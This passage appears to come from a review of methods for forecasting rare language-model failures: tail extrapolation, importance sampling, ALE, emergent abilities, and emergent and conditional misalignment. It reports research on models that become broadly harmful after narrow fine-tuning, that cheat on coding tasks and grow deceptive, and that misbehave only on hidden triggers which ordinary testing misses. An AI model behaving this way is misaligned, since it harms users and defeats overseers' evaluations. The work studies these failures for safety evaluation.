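Suppose that p is 0.001 for the one-in-100 query and 0.01 for the one-in-1,000 query. A line through these two points gives the last two rows of this table:

| Rarity of the query | p | −log p | Score |
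|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

The score rises by 0.41 each time the rarity increases tenfold. A deployment of 100,000 queries should therefore include about one that gets the harmful answer 13% of the time, although almost no query in the test got it more than 1% of the time. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. A straight line through log p would multiply p by ten with each tenfold increase in rarity, giving an impossible probability of 10 for a one-in-a-million query.

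The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls almost in a straight line as the score rises.

The same line can forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen level of risk, or the chance that a deployment produces at least one failure:

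P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, that chance is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. They compared these forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

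| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a risk level: average error, in powers of ten* | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure: average error, in powers of ten* | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*From tests of 1,000 queries.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong.

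In a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether an app developer's instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, could lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when developers most need a forecast. In those cases, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

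None of these forecasts covered a deployment more than about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT messages means extending the line by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Even on that plot, though, the distance is about twice what they tested, and any slight bend in the true curve would cause a larger error the further the line extends.

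### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine why these forecasts go wrong. Apart from a remainder that is often small, they divide the error into three parts:

forecast score − actual highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing inputs

Rank noise comes from assigning each top score a fixed rarity. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity varies by chance and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score averages about one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the method assigns it. The top ten scores therefore cover a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast usually too high. This could partly explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

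Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to scores that follow a curve. It can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the model.

The most worrying part of the error is that missing inputs make the forecast too low. In the worked example above, suppose that one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line still predicts 0.13 for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. But that deployment would contain about five such queries. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because the ordinary queries carry no information about the trick.

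Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against treating the forecast as an upper limit, although an offensive first word is a narrow kind of failure.

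### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the larger set from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore makes only adjustments that should lower a prompt's risk score.

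They tested this version on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for either ordinary safety training or a statistical correction to the forecast.

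In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. Training it to be forecastable cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, but simply training it to perform better cut the error 15-fold. Training for forecastability was better only after a statistical correction to both forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold.

The password result is of limited use because training also cut the highest probability of a leak by a factor of about 10^40, and developers have little need to forecast so small a risk. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is more informative. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat messages, so typical errors roughly halved.

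A model could also learn to do well on the risk score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of an answer, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model leaked it in none.

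The remedy does not solve the general problem of missing inputs. The training prompts included the rare attacks, and the team tested only new examples of the same kinds of input. Developers cannot include an attack they have never thought of in the training set, so their forecast could still be too low. The method is more useful to developers who already have a large collection of realistic prompts and need to forecast repeatedly from small tests.

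### Harmful answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

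| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one hateful request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 7 million. Among 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the riskiest had a chance of about one in 700. So a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to the risk when other people ask for the same thing in different words.

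### Reweighting and extrapolation

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still usually misses failures that occur once in a million answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of such failures with fewer runs. The models in the study always gave the same output for a given input, so failures were rare only because the inputs that caused them were rare. Later researchers have applied both ideas to outputs that a model rarely gives to the same input.

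Wu and Hilton used two approaches. The first was importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then reweights the results to correct for this. Uesato and colleagues had used it for driving and walking agents, and Wu and Hilton applied it by choosing input tokens that made a particular output token more likely. The second was activation extrapolation, which estimates how often a model's internal values would produce a failure without needing to observe one. Their main version splits the final internal values from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different runs, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

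The researchers tested both methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The target outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured separately with 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Importance sampling has to find failures before it can reweight them, and finding them is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability as one in 2^256. Such cases are a good reason to keep developing extrapolation, even though it did worse in the experiments.

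The best estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a new method that searches a model's internal values for failures in stages. The new method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation in two of three models when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that bias.

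Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They added a vector to the model's internal values that made harmful answers more likely, then sampled answers from this altered model and reweighted them. The estimates matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

### Making a failure common and extrapolating back

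In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. As they moved the mixture towards the original model, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line. They extrapolated this line to estimate the original model's rate.

The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating exact rates. The task was to identify, among prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 100 tries, those that would produce at least one in 100,000. A reader also pointed out a weakness in a comment on the post. Suppose the original model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, while the altered model only ever uses "numbskull". The extrapolation would estimate only the rate of the rarer insult, one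 in a million, which is about a tenth of the true overall rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed this idea further in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret passwords in a fixed amount of time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures before or after training, so they cannot show whether the training helped.

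ALE requires two versions of the model, one from before the safety training and one from after it:

1. **Amplify.** For each possible next token, the program compares the two versions' probabilities and pushes the choice in the opposite direction to the training. A setting α controls the strength. At α = −1 the result is the trained model, at α = 0 it is the earlier version, and above 0 failures become increasingly common.
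2. **Locate.** The program samples answers at many values of α and measures how far their probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version. This helps it choose a value at which failures are common but their rate has not started to level off. Nobody has to check the answers for failures at this stage.
3. **Estimate.** Testers check 1,024 new answers at the chosen value. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the rate is changing with α.
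4. The program extends the line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

In formula form, the tokens' probabilities are

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − constant

and the estimated failure rate at any value β is

P(β) = P(α) × e^(s × (β − α))

where s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5. If s were 1.7, the trained model would fail in 0.121 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 95,000 answers. An error of 10% in the slope would change this result by a factor of about 2.5, so the measurement should be as close to the original model as the number of failures allows.

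Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. The failures were in short pieces of code, of which 29 were single expressions and 12 were whole functions. The team also compared ALE with two forms of importance sampling:

| | ALE | Reweighting ALE's answers | Importance sampling with a labelled pilot |
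|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, single expressions | 1.36 times | 1.35 times | 1.19 times |
| Typical error, functions | 1.39 times | 1.30 times | 1.42 times |
| Largest error, functions | 8 times | 77 times | 63 times |
| Answers checked for failure | 21,500 | the same 21,500 | 76,800 |

The methods' typical errors were similar, but ALE avoided the largest ones. Both forms of importance sampling failed badly when the amplified model seldom wrote the faulty programs that the trained model wrote. In these cases ALE could still estimate the slope from other failures, though only if those failures became rarer at about the same pace. ALE reduces computing less than it reduces checking, because its second step brings the total to about 69,000 answers.

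This is good evidence that the method works for one model and a narrow kind of failure. The method also requires every next-token probability from both versions, which must use the same set of tokens. The developer has this access, as does anyone testing a model whose earlier and later versions are both public, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not.

### Sampling without an altered model

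Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues borrowed from physics, uses only the original model, so it avoids the mismatch between that model and an altered one. The method generates many answers at once, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It then copies answers in some groups and drops answers in others, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

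Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished stories seem to be turning toxic. The program could continue 500 copies from this group and 500 from the rest. The first group still has a total weight of 1%, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.002%. If 20 of those copies end up toxic and none from the second group do, the estimated rate of toxic stories is 0.04%. The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the stories, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

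Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With the best grouping, based on the model's internal values, the method was about as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many stories. When it grouped stories only by how toxic they already were, it needed more than twice as many stories as ordinary sampling to be equally precise. Even with the best grouping, estimates from individual runs varied by more than the true probability.

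The method looks better when compared with other estimators. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14 to 26%, compared with 31 to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But each average came from only five runs, and the failure rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were high enough for ordinary sampling to measure easily.

Another option is to revise finished answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the unusual property they are studying. Repeating this produces many rare stories, which they reweight to estimate how often the model would write such stories. They used the method to study children's stories that are unusually hard to read, so its value for safety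 testing is unproven.

All these estimators for rare outputs need more than the finished answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only prompts and answers but estimates the effect of rare inputs. RareTrap generates random strings of tokens, keeps those that cause the most extreme answers, searches for similar strings, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the strings pass each of four successive thresholds, the probability that a random string passes all four is one in 10,000.

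Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study excessively long answers in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive answers in the ten open ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs. They warn that the results do not show how often these failures happen in real use, because users do not write prompts like the artificial ones tested. The method is more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

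| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues' line | Inputs | Many answers per query, or token probabilities | The test may lack a rare kind of input |
| RareTrap | Inputs | Answers only | Artificial prompts |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | Outputs | Model weights | The altered model may fail in different ways |
| ALE | Outputs | Token probabilities from two versions | The failure rate may not follow a straight line |
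| Weighted ensemble sampling | Outputs | Control over unfinished answers, and usually internal values | Little or no saving if the grouping is poor |

Developers need to account for both kinds of rarity, and they can combine the methods to do so. An estimator for rare outputs can supply the probability for each query, and Jones and colleagues' line can extend the results to more queries. Angell and colleagues tried a similar combination on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the highest risks in the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every original request in both.

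### Failures that nobody specified

Every method here needs a rule for recognising the failure, such as a password, a list of offensive words or a judge model. The method then estimates how often that failure occurs, or how likely the worst query is to cause it. The estimate can be accurate and still leave out other failures, because the rule does not cover them. In the secure-code example, a rule that checked only whether a program compares passwords safely would pass a longer program that also saved them in a public file.

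This problem is less serious for aircraft and Go programs, because a near collision or a lost game counts as a failure whatever caused it. KataGo's attackers did not need to know about loops to discover that the program mishandled them. There is no equally complete definition of failure for language models. A judge that looks for any harmful answer covers more than a list of words but can make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge does not recognise.

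The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. Such methods could cover failures that a search would never find. But they would still need a definition of catastrophic behaviour, so they would help with unknown causes more than with unknown kinds of failure.

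Developers can at least keep their samples and check them again when someone identifies a new problem. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold for what counted as a toxic story after sampling. At the lowest threshold, weighted ensemble estimates were within 1 to 14% of the true rate. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was about 58% too low, because the method had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. Reading a varied sample of unusual answers also helps, since a person may notice a failure that no existing rule would count.

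## Language models that change with scale or further training

The forecasts for language models each describe one fixed model, but developers soon replace that model with a larger one or train it further on new data. Either change can produce failures that no test of the old model could have found. Uesato and colleagues could predict a strong agent's failures from weaker versions because the weaker versions failed more often in the same situations. This method does not work if the old model never failed in the new way. For example, a small model may pass every safety test on malware because it can't write any, while a larger model trained by the same recipe can.

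### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until they reached 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump, because those scores stayed flat as the models grew.

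When performance stays flat as models grow, researchers can also misidentify the cause. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might explain this. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the design changes they had proposed. A model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that a model three times its size will also fail.

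### All-or-nothing scoring

Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers score answers, according to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p and that an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

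| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with a p of 0.5 has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

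"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to check whether all-or-nothing scoring explains sudden jumps in ability. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With the strict score but many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing. Rescoring the same answers is stronger evidence than that percentage, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those scores.

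Even given this reply, the jumps can still do harm, because some tasks succeed only when every part is correct. A bank transfer with nine of its ten digits correct still loses the customer's money, and a ten-step cyberattack does its damage only if all ten steps work. On such tasks, anyone who uses the model or suffers from its use sees a steep change in results.

A smooth measure also helps only if testers know in advance what to measure. For arithmetic, they can track the probability of the correct digits, but for a failure nobody has thought of, they have no correct answer to track. Wei and colleagues had already used a similar measure on six tasks. They found that small models were improving before their scores moved, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

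Some jumps in performance still appear when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found them on two sets of exam questions even when they measured the probability of the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and the results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. A developer who trains one small model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a larger one just because of the seed.

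### Predicting when a jump will come

Du and colleagues looked for a better predictor of test scores than model size. They trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematics problems, scores were no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

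The loss threshold is useful because developers can forecast a larger model's loss quite accurately. But Du and colleagues found the threshold using models that had already crossed it, and it would be different for a model trained on different text or with a different tokenizer.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find the threshold before any model had crossed it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples of one task:

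1. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, nearly all of which scored at or near chance.
2. They fine-tuned each version on different amounts of data from the task. With more data, weaker versions began to succeed.
3. They fitted a curve showing how the threshold moves as the amount of data shrinks.
4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

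In formula form, a model with loss L, fine-tuned on D examples, scores

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score from guessing, E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the values later measured in larger models on all four tasks. The method worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed on MMLU, a set of exam questions, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and 1.9 and 2.3 times less on the other two tasks.

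An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test that every Llama 2 model failed, and predicted success at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. By their conversion, that loss corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained that model, so the prediction is untested.

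Forecasts are much better once models have begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted such improvements 1,000 times the compute ahead. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple formula to the accuracy Q and training compute C of many small models:

−log Q = A / C^α

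Researchers fitted a formula to language models' scores on twelve benchmarks, then used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will start to succeed.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts on one benchmark over about a hundredfold increase in compute, with larger errors beyond that. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of published models to make such forecasts. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve with a fixed formula.

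These averages hide many irregular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or showed no clear trend. The same task could also behave differently in two studies that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that results on some safety tests also get worse with scale, or get worse and then better, which makes small models a less reliable guide to larger ones.

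### A warning from inside a small model

Scores and loss are measured from outside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead looked for an internal component that forms before the ability that depends on it. The ability was induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding what came after the earlier copy. Induction depends on a component that attends to the previous token.

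Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 85% of the way to that point. A rule based on the loss predicted the ability 50 steps before it appeared. For each of 15 models held back for testing, Howe predicted an interval of about 300 steps in which the ability would appear, and all 15 predictions were correct.

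Howe then tried to make the warning fail by designing an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token is useful for something other than induction. Ten models trained on this language all triggered the warning, although none of them could learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of induction in the model's behaviour. The result is impressive for small models, but researchers understand induction unusually well, and nobody has a comparable list of components for deception or sabotage.

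### Emergent misalignment

Further training can change a model's behaviour without making it any larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* mentions an experiment in which ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow fault can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

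One fine-tuning dataset has 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. The users do not ask for flaws, and the answers do not mention them. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

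Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment came from the malicious intent implied by providing such code when nobody had asked for it.

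Other teams have reproduced the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 16.67% to 35.00% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Models fine-tuned on good answers rarely gave misaligned ones.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that flawed training data in fields other than coding can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice them.

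The same team ruled out two simple explanations. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became just as misaligned, so the cause is not merely that fine-tuning weakens safety training. Rewarding a model for bad answers through reinforcement learning also produced the effect, so the model does not need harmful text to copy. But most of these datasets were artificial. Fine-tuning on ordinary human writing had much milder effects, and a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

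### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A developer could probably catch a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe models that are much harder to catch in *Conditional misalignment*. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned two models on the mixture, and asked eight unrelated questions 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

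| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The format contains no reference to harm and does not make the original models misbehave. It triggers misbehavior because it resembles the insecure examples. The helpful conversations seem to have taught the models to behave well in conversation without stopping them from misbehaving around code.

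A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It also did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

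Ordinary validation misses such failures because its questions do not contain the trigger. Asking those questions a million times would only measure their low failure rate more precisely. A random sample of real requests could also easily miss a rare trigger. But a company that put every question into a code template would see the failure frequently.

Testers who have the training data can do much better than guess. Every trigger in the study resembled something in the training examples, so testers could look for unusual groups of examples and use their formats, subjects and phrases in new tests. Outside auditors usually can't do this because developers seldom publish their training data.

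Dubiński and colleagues also revisited one of the original controls by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Its answers to plain questions were almost all harmless, as before, but 7.1% were misaligned when the question came with a classroom request like those in the training data. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. A legitimate purpose therefore reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 but did not eliminate it.

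### Repairs that leave the trigger

Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment easy to repair. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 helpful conversations, then tested the models with the Python format. The models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate for plain questions. That is still a large improvement, but a developer who tested only plain questions would overestimate how well the repair had worked.

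Another repair worked less well, mostly replacing one trigger with another. Ninety training examples had taught a model to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question asked for a particular format. With that format, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers. To prevent this, the team trained new models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which gave them an innocent reason for the strange answers. Most of the new models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

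*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training then made the model safe in chat-like conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A test set made up only of chats would have missed the remaining misalignment.

### What changes inside the model

To find out why a narrow fault spreads, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. The comparison had four steps:

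1. They gave both models the same 44 prompts and measured the average activity of 2.1 million features.
2. They kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it began to give harmful answers, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether they stopped.
4. They read the texts that activated the most influential features.

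Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

The likely explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code than a helpful one, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the malicious character and makes the model more likely to say other things that character would say. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Strengthening the feature makes a normal model misbehave, which is good evidence that the feature is a cause of the misbehavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found similar changes in other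 models, where features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play became stronger and those for refusal and empathy became weaker. However, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

The toxic persona feature also gave some advance warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while ordinary tests found no misalignment until the share of bad data was between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

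The models in the 5% result passed their tests, but the feature may have been detecting a failure that the plain questions could not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code do give misaligned answers in the Python format. This is not proof, because the two teams used different mixtures.

It is too early to rely on such a warning. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they searched without using the misalignment prompts, the most important features were still among the 100 whose activation had risen most, but someone would have had to recognise them. A model trained to write crime novels might also activate the toxic persona feature for harmless reasons, much as Howe's artificial language set off a false alarm.

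### Forecasting from the training data

An internal signal appears only after a developer has trained the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict before training which combinations of model and dataset will make a given failure significantly more common. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

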